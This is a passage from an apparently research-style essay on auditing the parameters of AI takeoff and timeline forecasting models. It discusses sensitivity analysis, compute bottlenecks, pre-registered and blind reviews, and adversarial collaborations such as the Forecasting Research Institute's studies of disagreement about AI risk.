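The central estimates mostly differ by less than the width of a single range. Ten doublings take about three times as long as the first one alone at the top of Tadepalli's range, and about 3,600 times as long at the bottom, where progress practically stops.

The choice of field can determine whether takeoff looks fast. A reviewer who doubts a fast takeoff could object that progress in language models is hard to measure, and rely on chess instead, while one who expects a fast takeoff could object that chess programs are nothing like language models. Both objections are reasonable, and a fair reviewer would apply both to every row.

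Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if research productivity rises by at least 15% for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive for each of the 16 points that Claude had gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

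Changing one input can reverse this conclusion. The paper also cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold, 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year. Replacing the threefold figure with these gives thresholds of 18%, 13% and 7%, only the last of which is below 9%. The break-even point is about sevenfold growth. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their own speed-up. If it was twofold, each point added only about 4%, and even tenfold growth would not reverse the conclusion.

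### What changing one parameter at a time misses

Tadepalli's model is a good example of how parameters can look harmless when tested separately, because it has a second condition for an intelligence explosion. AI must also take over new research tasks fast enough that the tasks only people can do don't hold up the rest. A number similar to r measures this, and it must also exceed 1. At the central values it is 3.45.

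One input sets how much of the remaining human work AI takes over each time its time horizon doubles. The central value implies 60%. The low value implies about 30% and lowers the result to 1.4. Another input describes how well progress on one research task can make up for lack of progress on another. Setting it to its minimum, where nothing can make up for a missing task, gives 1.3. No single input can bring the result below 1, so a tornado diagram would show this condition as safe. Setting these two inputs to their low values together gives 0.5. In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo simulation, the condition fails in 15% of draws.

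METR's simpler timeline model partly avoids this problem. When Kwa moved one parameter, the simulation drew the others at random instead of holding them at their central values. The two parameters that mattered most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate more research. Even a pessimistic value for the first gave a date of 2034, and the second delayed the date past 2036 only near the top of its range. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would generally require pessimistic values for both.

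Variance-based methods measure such interactions. A parameter's first-order Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the parameter's exact value. Tadepalli calculated these shares for whether an explosion occurs:

| Input | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research inputs | 11% |
| The other four inputs combined | 5% |
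| Left over, from interactions | 39% |

A Sobol index measures how much an input affects the result but not in which direction, which limits its use in an audit for bias. By this measure, efficiency growth is the input to check most carefully, but its index would be the same if faster growth made an explosion less likely. The auditor should therefore also compare the results for low and high values of the input. In Tadepalli's simulation, an explosion occurs in 49% of all draws, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

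Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. To show how much of an estimate rests on evidence, Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for an event, the strength of the evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance. A probability of 25% could summarise either 0.25, 0.75 and 0 or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

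All of these tests keep the model's equations fixed. In the 1980s the economist Edward Leamer proposed extreme-bounds analysis for studies in which researchers disagree about which variables to include. The analyst tries every combination of the disputed variables and reports the lowest and highest estimates. In his best-known example, on the death penalty, Leamer imagined researchers with different views about which variables mattered. For most of them, the bounds included both a deterrent effect and the opposite.

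A critic can make a result look fragile with one absurd combination of choices, because a single combination can set a bound. A specification curve also shows the results between the bounds. The analyst lists all the defensible ways to do the analysis, runs each of them, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. Someone can still skew the curve by filling the list with near-copies of a favourite analysis, so a fair list needs a rule for what counts as a separate choice.

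### The dispute over computing power

The formula for r assumes that better software always means proportionally more research. Sceptics object that AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. The usual model of this is

pace = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is computing power and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The parameter α is the weight on computing power, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace it. If ρ is negative, there is a ceiling. However much labour AI supplies, research can't go faster than α^(1/ρ) times today's pace until computing power grows.

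| ρ | Ceiling, if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | none |

Equal steps in ρ again change the ceiling by very different factors. Raising ρ by 0.1 from −0.2 multiplies the ceiling by 32, while lowering it by 0.1 divides the ceiling by about 3.

Epoch AI argued from a study of American manufacturing, where ρ is about −0.4, that a software-only takeoff would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and Davidson gives seven reasons not to apply them directly to AI. Two of these only make the estimates less reliable. One is that economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence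 explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The other five all favour a higher ρ and so a faster takeoff:

- Over longer periods, businesses reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and estimates of ρ come out closer to zero.
- The estimates cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones.
- More efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so the number of experiments can grow with fixed computing power.
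- The estimates imply ceilings that seem too low.
- Research can switch to whichever method needs the least computing power.

This set of patches is one-directional but not careless. Davidson considers the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and answers that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade without slowing progress. The essay also lowers Davidson's own earlier assumption of ρ = 0 to a range of −0.2 to 0, which slows takeoff. Davidson thinks this matters little at first. With a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives 10 times today's pace at −0.2 and 32 times at 0. With 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 20 and 316. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%.

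The objection about low ceilings judges an input by the output it produces, so high ceilings need the same check. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, but the preferred range includes −0.1, which implies a ceiling of 1,024, and a reader could equally doubt that. The AI Futures Project, whose median is −0.15, did check the upper end, but with the roles of labour and computing power reversed. According to METR's note, Lifland rejected zero because unlimited computing power would then produce unlimited progress with the same researchers. Kwa used zero anyway, partly because the ratio of labour to computing power changes too little before 2036 for the choice to matter much.

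Davidson also left α at 0.5 throughout, which matters as much as ρ. METR's model gives labour a share of 12 to 35%, leaving 65 to 88% for computing power. With those weights and a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to between 2 and 9. If computing power's weight is 30%, the ceiling rises to 411. METR's shares are also guesses, but they are a better-supported reason for a slower takeoff than any that Davidson's list addresses.

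Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how AI companies substitute between labour and computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should buy much more computing power per employee as computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. This elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a value of 1 or more means there is no ceiling.

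Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments it could support at the size of a company's largest models. Those models had grown so fast that the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

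The same data therefore imply either no bottleneck or an absolute one. Changing details within each version never reversed its result, so a reviewer who tested only one version would have thought its result robust. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first version relies on better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. The second depends heavily on their assumption that research always used a third as much computing power as training, which implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

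### Pairing each patch with its opposite

The modellers can require anyone who proposes a patch to also present the best-supported patch that would move the output the other way, whether it changes the same parameter or a different one. They judge both patches by the same standard and record both in the change log. They may accept one and reject the other, because the requirement is only meant to make someone search in both directions. If the proposer finds no credible opposing patch, the modellers record where the proposer looked.

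The papers on takeoff already contain material for several pairs.

| Patch | Effect on takeoff | Opposite patch | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise ρ, because factory data ignore smarter workers | Faster | Give computing power more than half the weight in research | Slower |
| Lower efficiency growth, because most past gains appeared only as training runs got larger | Slower | Assume that researchers would find other gains if training runs stopped growing | Faster |
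| Raise efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold a year | Faster | Raise the growth of research inputs, because companies now use far more AI in research | Slower |
| Lower the engineers' reported fourfold speed-up | Slower | Give recent months more weight, because AI's help has been increasing | Faster |

The evidence for the second pair comes from researchers who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. They found that only about 2.6-fold of a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale. If computing power stopped growing, most gains of that kind might stop too. Cunningham and colleagues offer the opposite reading, that researchers looked for methods suited to large training runs because training runs were growing, and would otherwise have looked for different methods.

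For the third pair, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues mention this but keep threefold growth in research inputs, because the share was probably still small and their efficiency figure dates from 2024. An auditor might accept that reason, but should then ask whether a tenfold efficiency figure from 2026 belongs beside input growth from an earlier period.

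### Ranges that favour one side

The simplest way to tilt a sensitivity analysis is to end a range where the conclusion would change. Eth and Davidson's range for r runs from 1 to 4. Progress slows down only when r is below 1, so a test limited to this range could never show a takeoff dying out. Davidson and Houlden's range starts at 0.4, so it does allow this. The two papers use different evidence, and starting at 1 may be an honest choice, but an auditor should check any range that stops at the value where the conclusion changes.

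Another check is to see which published estimates the range leaves out, and whether they all fall on one side. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. The study of retrained designs, one of four sources for the central value, implies growth of only 1.1-fold, which is below the range. The tenfold estimate is above it, although it concerns training more than the cost of running AI. If the omitted estimates had all been on one side, Tadepalli would have needed a reason for leaving out each one.

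Lopsided ranges can also create a gap between the result with every parameter at its central value and the median of all runs. In Tadepalli's second condition, the central result is 3.45 and the median is 2.01. Most of this gap arises because the ranges for two inputs extend much further towards slow automation than towards fast. The gap has little effect on the conclusion, because efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. If automation were the bottleneck, the same ranges could change the conclusion. The equations can also create a gap, so the auditor should repeat the simulation with ranges that extend evenly in both directions to find out whether the ranges or the equations are responsible.

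Modellers sometimes lean one way on purpose. Kwa describes three assumptions in METR's model as deliberately conservative: time horizons don't grow at an accelerating rate, AI never automates all research, and progress on one task can't make up for delay on another. All three make the predicted date later, while treating labour and computing power as easier to substitute for each other makes it somewhat earlier. The cautious assumptions make a median of 2032 more persuasive to a sceptic, but it isn't a central estimate, and averaging it with forecasts that are meant to be central would bias the average towards later dates. Getting a range from this model would require running it again with three equally aggressive assumptions.

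## Fixing the review before anyone sees its effect

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a parameter matters, but someone still has to choose its central value. A reviewer who can see the forecast while choosing may keep looking for evidence until the forecast date seems right. In a pre-registered parameter review, the reviewers publish their plan, settle every value without seeing the new forecast, and then run the model once.

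### A plan for the review

Before looking at any evidence, the reviewers:

1. freeze the model, by posting the exact code and values under review and a cut-off date for evidence
2. list every parameter, including constants buried in the code
3. give each parameter the same number of hours or, if time is short, draw the ones to check at random
4. state what evidence would raise each value and what would lower it
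5. set a stopping rule, such as ending when the hours run out
6. promise to publish every finding, including checks that change nothing
7. agree to run the revised model only once, after every value is final

Spending six hours reviewing each of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model would take one person about five weeks. With only two weeks, the reviewer could check 13 parameters chosen at random. Many errors would remain, but random selection would not favour finding errors that make the forecast date too early over errors that make it too late. Influential parameters can get more time if the measure of influence ignores direction, as a Sobol index does.

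The AI Futures Project's three-parameter timeline model, which with Kokotajlo's values puts full coding automation about 21 months after August 2026, makes a convenient example. A plan for reviewing it might include these entries:

| Parameter | Frozen value | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present coding uplift | 2x | A controlled trial of current AI finds more than 2x | Staff turn out to overestimate their own speed-up | 8 |
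| Doubling time of uplift minus one | 5 months | Staff have become more prone to exaggerate, so past growth was slower than it looked | Two new surveys in a row show faster doubling | 8 |
| Uplift needed to replace all coders | 20x | A company at 20x still can't do without its coders | AI can replace coders while using slower methods than theirs | 8 |

The plan also needs a rule for combining existing evidence. Kokotajlo drew on several estimates of present uplift. A METR trial found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

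With 1.12x for the trial, the geometric mean of the three is about 2x, the value Kokotajlo chose. A reviewer who discards the staff survey as self-flattery gets 1.4x, and the wait grows to 28 months. One who discards the trial as unrepresentative gets 2.6x and a wait of 18 months. Both exclusions are defensible, so the reviewers should decide whether to make them before anyone calculates the dates.

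Suppose the review lowers present uplift to 1.7x, shortens the doubling time to 4.5 months and raises the required uplift to 25x. If the reviewers reran the model after each change, they would see the wait go from 21 months to 24, back to 21, and then to 23. They could then find a reason to stop after the first change if they wanted a late date, or after the second if they wanted an early one. If they ran the model only once, after all three changes, they would see only the 23 months.

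### Hiding the answer in physics

Physicists call this kind of precaution blind analysis. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, trace it to Frank Dunnington, who measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in 1932. Dunnington warned that experimenters can unconsciously seek "corrections and refinements which shift the results in the desired direction". He asked his machinist to set one angle in the apparatus close to, but not exactly at, 340 degrees. He did not learn the exact angle, which he needed to calculate the answer, until he had finished everything else.

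In the modern version, a computer adds a secret number to the result. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, introduced this method when it measured a small difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Its software displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C,

where the computer chose both the sign and the constant C at random. The constant hid the answer, and the sign hid which way each correction moved it. The team had to remove the sign early in order to evaluate its systematic errors, but it kept the constant secret until a week before announcing the result.

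*Observation of Direct CP Violation in K(S,L) to ππ Decays* (Alavi-Harati, Albuquerque and colleagues, 1999) reported KTeV's result as 28.0, in units of one ten-thousandth. An earlier Fermilab experiment had found 7.4, a European one 23, and most recent theoretical estimates were around 10 or lower. If the physicists had watched the number settle so far above expectations, they would have been strongly tempted to look for mistakes that made it too high.

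There was such a mistake. *Measurements of Direct CP Violation, CPT Symmetry, and Other Parameters* reports that the team later reanalysed the same data and got 23.2. The drop of 4.8 was larger than the 2.8 the team had allowed for systematic error. The biggest single contribution (1.7) came mainly from correcting an error in how the analysis described scattered kaons. Of the nine changes to the analysis, seven lowered the result and two raised it. Nine tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. A random difference between two simulations accounted for the rest of the drop.

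Blinding therefore didn't prevent an honest error. A team that could see the high figure and distrusted it might have found the error sooner, but it would have had less reason to look for the two changes that raised the result. Klein and Roodman also say that the evidence of physicists biasing their results is circumstantial. They found that past measurements of four quantities were closer to the averages published before them than to today's values, but a shared flaw in technique could have the same effect.

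A published AI model is harder to blind than an experiment because reviewers already know its old forecast. If the frozen model gives May 2028 and the blinded software displays May 2031, a reviewer can subtract to find the offset. A reviewer can also discover the secret sign by entering a longer doubling time, which must make the date later, and watching which way the displayed date moves. The reviewers should therefore see no forecast until the end. *Flexible Yet Fair*, which recommends blind analysis to psychologists, notes that it takes at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to design the analysis. In a model review, an outsider could run the code and report only whether it works. A hidden offset is more useful for a new model that nobody has run yet.

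The reviewers should hide as little as possible beyond the date the model predicts. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who missed a signal about 100 times larger than an earlier experiment's upper limit because the team was concentrating on reducing background noise. The critic titotal found AI 2027's interpolation bug by running the model backwards and noticing an absurd speed-up for 2022. Blind reviewers can still do that check, because they can compare the model with past years without seeing its predicted date.

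### What registered reports have achieved

Evidence that a fixed plan reduces bias comes mostly from psychology and neighbouring fields. In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect any data, and commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. *Practical routes to preregistration* says that the researchers can then make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, and that more than 300 journals offer the format.

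Registered reports confirm their authors' hypotheses much less often than ordinary papers do. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. In sport and exercise science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found support for 54% of hypotheses in registered reports and 79% in ordinary papers. The sample included only ten registered reports, and when only the first hypothesis in each paper was counted, the gap narrowed to 70% against 86%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

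Part of the gap may exist because researchers choose the format for riskier hypotheses. Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, is a useful test because most scientists think there is nothing to find. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples from that field, found that 8.4% of tests in registered papers were significant (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 16.8%), compared with 28.4% in unregistered ones. Only the registered figure is consistent with chance alone.

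Despite a common worry, registered reports don't seem to make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

Posting a plan without a journal to enforce it has a weaker record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others and found no sign that preregistration had reduced p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until its result is significant. Many researchers don't follow their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published, preregistered studies of brain waves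 fully kept to theirs.

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to a format, but they suggest that outside enforcement matters more than the plan itself. Modellers who post a plan on their own blog and judge their own compliance lack that enforcement. A funder or journal could act as the editor by approving the plan, holding the frozen code and publishing the result whichever way the date moves.

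### Structured expert elicitation

Many parameters in AI risk models rely on expert opinion because there is no data, and risk analysts in other fields have long had procedures for collecting expert opinions. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Some protocols ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that the guess doesn't narrow the range. Cooke's method includes questions whose answers the organisers already know, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on them.

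These procedures resemble a pre-registered review in that the organisers fix the questions in advance, every expert answers all of them, and a formula combines the answers. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises worked roughly this way, first alone and then in discussion. The cyber risk models that apply Murray and colleagues' method combined a Delphi study of human experts with estimates from language models.

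However, experts can usually see the answer during elicitation. The superforecasters gave an overall probability of catastrophe as well as a number for each premise, so they could check whether the product matched their instinct and adjust the premises if it didn't. In the cyber study, the expert who flagged implausible language model estimates could see the numbers when deciding which ones to question. Both projects could have reduced the problem by locking the inputs before calculating the result.

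### Partial attempts in AI forecasting

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full pre-registered review of an AI risk model, though the AI Futures Project has tried parts of one.

In late 2025, while answering titotal's critique, Lifland asked whether each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the last, and by how much. He estimated the relative difficulty of doublings at different horizons from his own coding experience, without seeing what the estimates implied for the model's equation. He thought a four-month project demands much more planning and error-correction than a one-month project, and the difference between a four-hour task and a one-hour task is smaller. Compared with his estimates, the equation made progress speed up too much at short horizons relative to long ones.

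The blind estimates did not settle whether to change the equation, because Lifland had no rule for what to do if they conflicted with it. He tried other equations, found none that was both simple and a better fit, and kept the old one. He also knew the consequences of the new rate of acceleration when he chose it, and he rejected stronger acceleration partly because it fitted past data poorly. That is a sensible reason, but with a pre-registered plan he would have set the test of fit, and a threshold for failing it, before making the estimates.

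The group took a similar precaution when it fixed the interpolation bug. Before checking what the corrected formula implied about the past, it collected estimates from six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, of how much previous AI models had sped up research. The formula's results didn't match the estimates exactly, but the group judged the differences to be within the estimates' uncertainty. Because the estimates came first, nobody could adjust them to fit the formula.

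For the August 2026 update, the authors tried not to look at the model's results while choosing parameter values. The one exception they disclosed was Lifland, who had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. Readers can therefore discount Lifland's uplift-based forecast a little without distrusting the other authors' forecasts.

With Kokotajlo's parameters, the update's estimates based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave almost the same date for automated coding. This made him somewhat more confident, and he stressed that he had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the dates. If he had seen the dates first, their agreement would have meant very little. Even so, the three dates are not independent evidence, because one person with one general view of AI guessed all the parameters. The uplift method also needs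 only a few five-month doublings, so a forecaster can hardly avoid having a rough idea of the date it will give.

### Experts know which way a parameter pushes

The main objection to a blind review is that reviewers can still tell which way a change will move the forecast. Lifland did not need to run the model to know that easier doublings bring the date earlier. A reviewer who wants a late date can pick long doubling times and high thresholds without seeing the forecast.

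Blinding reviewers to the forecast addresses only part of the problem. It keeps a reviewer from aiming for a particular date, because they can't see how far away it is, and from stopping as soon as the forecast matches their hunch. It does much less about a reviewer who leans the same way on every parameter. The main protection against that is equal hours and evidence rules written in advance, because they force the reviewer to look for reasons to move each value in both directions.

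Modelers can ask specialists who have never seen the model to estimate its inputs. A chip analyst can estimate the growth of computing power, and a personnel manager can estimate how many researchers AI companies will hire, without knowing how either number affects a takeoff. This works for quantities that exist outside the model. But no outside profession studies the uplift at which AI could replace a company's coders, and most people who think about that question know what the answer implies.

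A specialist may also answer a slightly different question from the one the model needs. Economists who estimate how easily labour replaces capital in factories know nothing about takeoff models, so they have no reason to favour a fast or slow takeoff. But Davidson gave several reasons for thinking their figures don't apply to AI research, and someone who knows the model has to judge those reasons. That judgement can bring back the bias that using an outsider removed. Reviewers could reduce this risk by writing down the parameter's definition and any adjustment for AI before they ask the specialist for a number.

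Another remedy is to split the questions among reviewers. Klein and Roodman describe an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that needed two separate frequencies to calculate how strongly a particle called the muon responds to a magnetic field. A different group measured each frequency, and each group added its own secret offset before discussing results with the other, so neither could calculate the answer alone.

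Reviewers of the three-parameter model could do the same, with one group for each parameter. No group could then compensate for another's finding, for example by raising the required uplift because a shorter doubling time had made the date too early. But splitting doesn't help if all the groups are biased in the same direction. Suppose each group shifts its number by 10% toward a later date, giving a present uplift of 1.8x, a doubling time of 5.5 months and a required uplift of 22x. Each shift is small enough to defend, but together they lengthen the wait from 21 months to 26.

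Reviewers can sometimes also hide which way a choice about data would move the result. A computer can display results with random noise, a systematic bias or scrambled labels, so that analysts can't tell which choices help their hypothesis, as Stanford News (2015) explained in its introduction to an interview with the social psychologist Robert MacCoun. This method is called blind analysis, and MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter had just argued for its wider use in an essay in *Nature*. A modeller deciding which measurements of time horizons are too unreliable to use could do so with the names, dates and horizons of the AI models hidden, looking only at the number of tasks and the width of the error bars. The modeller would then not know whether removing a measurement would make the trend steeper or flatter.

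### Costs, late evidence and departures from the plan

A blind review takes longer. Klein and Roodman say that blinding slowed the experiments they describe only because analysts checked their work more carefully before looking at the answer. Roodman recounts in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that the BABAR collaboration, which studied particles called B mesons, had reservations at first but made blinding its standard method. Colleagues reviewed each result and asked for changes while it was still hidden. An AI forecasting group has only a few people, so the extra time would be a greater burden, and a review that took several months could be out of date when it appeared.

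Late evidence is the harder problem in a field that moves this fast. If a five-week review had begun in late October 2026, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace would have arrived partway through. Ignoring it would have made the review of little use for planning for 2027. But if reviewers can admit new evidence whenever they think it is important, they will tend to admit evidence that supports what they expected. The plan can instead require two runs, the first with evidence up to the cut-off date and the second with everything published since. The same rules for raising and lowering values apply to both.

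Sources disagree about how strictly a team must follow its plan after seeing the result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) holds that a procedure is fully blind only if the team agrees beforehand to accept the result without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives an unwritten rule that nothing should change "unless people would regard you as stupid not to do so". Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result the team knows is wrong, and would allow changes as long as the paper explains which steps came after the unblinding. MacCoun would label any analysis done after unblinding "post-blind" and treat it as less credible.

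Reviewers of a forecast can publish the planned run and the corrected run side by side. Suppose the planned run gives 2035 because someone entered a growth rate in the wrong units. Nobody should use that date, but readers can see how far the correction moved it and that the reviewers made the correction after seeing the result.

Departures made before the run need a record too. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* notes that a departure can make a test more or less demanding, so it isn't necessarily a fault. In psychology, however, researchers leave most departures unreported or report them unsystematically, according to *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting them. The change log can hold these departures if each entry states what the plan required, what the reviewers did instead and why, and whether anyone had seen the forecast by then. For example, if the reviewers spent twelve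 hours on the doubling time instead of eight, the entry should give the reason, because extra hours on one parameter could reintroduce selective scrutiny.

Authors can treat their own second thoughts the same way. In August 2026, the AI Futures model with Brendan Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030. Halstead thought this was overconfident but left the parameters unchanged, published a personal forecast of 60% beside the model's figure, and explained the difference.

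## Having opponents review the model together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about the answer review the model together, so each side has a reason to look for errors the other would miss. A pre-registered plan can give every parameter equal hours, but it can't make a reviewer who hopes for a late date look as hard for corrections that would move the date earlier as for those that would move it later.

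In the model with ten errors, a reviewer who finds 60% of the errors that make the date too early and 20% of those that make it too late leaves the date 1.6 years too late on average. If an opponent with the opposite rates also searches independently, together they find 68% of each kind, which removes the average bias and reduces the root-mean-square error from 2.9 years to 1.8. If the second reviewer instead has the same leanings as the first, they find 84% of the errors that make the date too early and 36% of those that make it too late. The bias then grows to 1.9 years, and the root-mean-square error falls only to 2.7.

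### Kahneman's proposal

Academic disputes usually go through a critique, a reply and a rejoinder, with each side writing separately. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted to replace this exchange with a method he described, in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, as "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint ...".

His best-known example concerns a common mistake about probability. People often judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about whether people still make this mistake when the question asks for numbers of people instead of probabilities. They made the same prediction for questions worded with "who are", but different predictions for "and are". *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001)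 reports their joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral arbiter. Asking for numbers did not remove the mistake under any wording, but with Hertwig's wordings it disappeared once the researchers took the filler items out of the list. The two men still interpreted the findings differently, and they and Mellers argue in the paper that a collaboration can succeed even if its members don't reach agreement.

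In the protocol that Mellers and colleagues suggest, a scholar who is tempted to write a critique proposes a joint study instead. If the disagreement is deep, both sides ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter, who referees disputes and collects the data. The two sides agree on the question and the test, and each states beforehand which results would change its mind. The arbiter writes these statements down so that nobody can reinterpret them later. Both sides also promise to publish together whatever the result. The idea was older than Mellers and colleagues thought, and an *Erratum* (2001) four months later credited Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez with a similar collaboration on whether people should help set their own goals.

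Participants tend to like the method, but they seldom concede. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most thought that the work was harder than usual and the result better, and 27 would do it again. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent had changed too little. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

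Opponents who work together can also fix their plan in advance. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, Bowes (2025) reports two pre-registered studies, with 6,181 participants in total, that tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence.

### A joint review of a model

Kahneman's opponents were disputing an experiment. Opponents who review a forecasting model can use much the same procedure:

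1. Both sides agree on the frozen version of the model and on which output they are disputing, such as the median date.
2. Each side separately lists the errors it sees, with the direction and size of each correction.
3. Each side then spends the same number of hours looking for errors whose correction would hurt its own case.
4. For each disputed parameter, the sides agree on a test and on what each possible result would do to the value.
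5. The arbiter decides which items count as errors and runs the revised model once, after every value is final.
6. Both sides sign the change log, including the rejected patches and any objections.

Signers confirm that the log accurately records what each side proposed and what the arbiter decided, but they may still think a decision was wrong.

The hardest part to enforce is each side's search for corrections that hurt its own case, because a side can offer trivial ones. If a side reports corrections totalling 20 months in its favour and two weeks against, the model's errors may really run mostly in one direction, or the side may not have looked hard for the others. Planting errors in both directions would help the arbiter tell which explanation is right.

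The sides also need to know which parameters cause their disagreement. In the AI Futures Project's three-parameter model, Kokotajlo's values put full coding automation about 21 months after August 2026. Suppose an opponent's values give 53 months. The arbiter can replace Kokotajlo's values with the opponent's, one at a time, to see how much each one changes the forecast.

| Value taken from the opponent | Wait (months) | Months added |
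|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | |
| Present uplift of 1.5x instead of 2x | 26.2 | 5.0 |
| Required uplift of 50x instead of 20x | 28.1 | 6.8 |
| Doubling time of eight months instead of five | 34.0 | 12.7 |
| All three | 52.9 | 31.7 |

The doubling time matters most, so the sides should look for a way to test it. If both accept a starting uplift of 2x, a five-month doubling time predicts an uplift of 6.3x a year later, and an eight-month doubling time predicts 3.8x. The sides can agree now to use whatever doubling time the survey implies, so that neither can dismiss the result because it dislikes it. An uplift of 5x, for example, would imply a doubling time of six months.

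### From the persuasion tournament to the 2023 study

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the largest experiments in getting opponents to discuss AI risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and deliberation. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

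Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk, or that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The institute therefore put a smaller group through a more intensive process in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this process in detail.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept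 either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Moderators ran about 35 of the calls. The institute also gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, but it arranged no equivalent course on the case for low risk.

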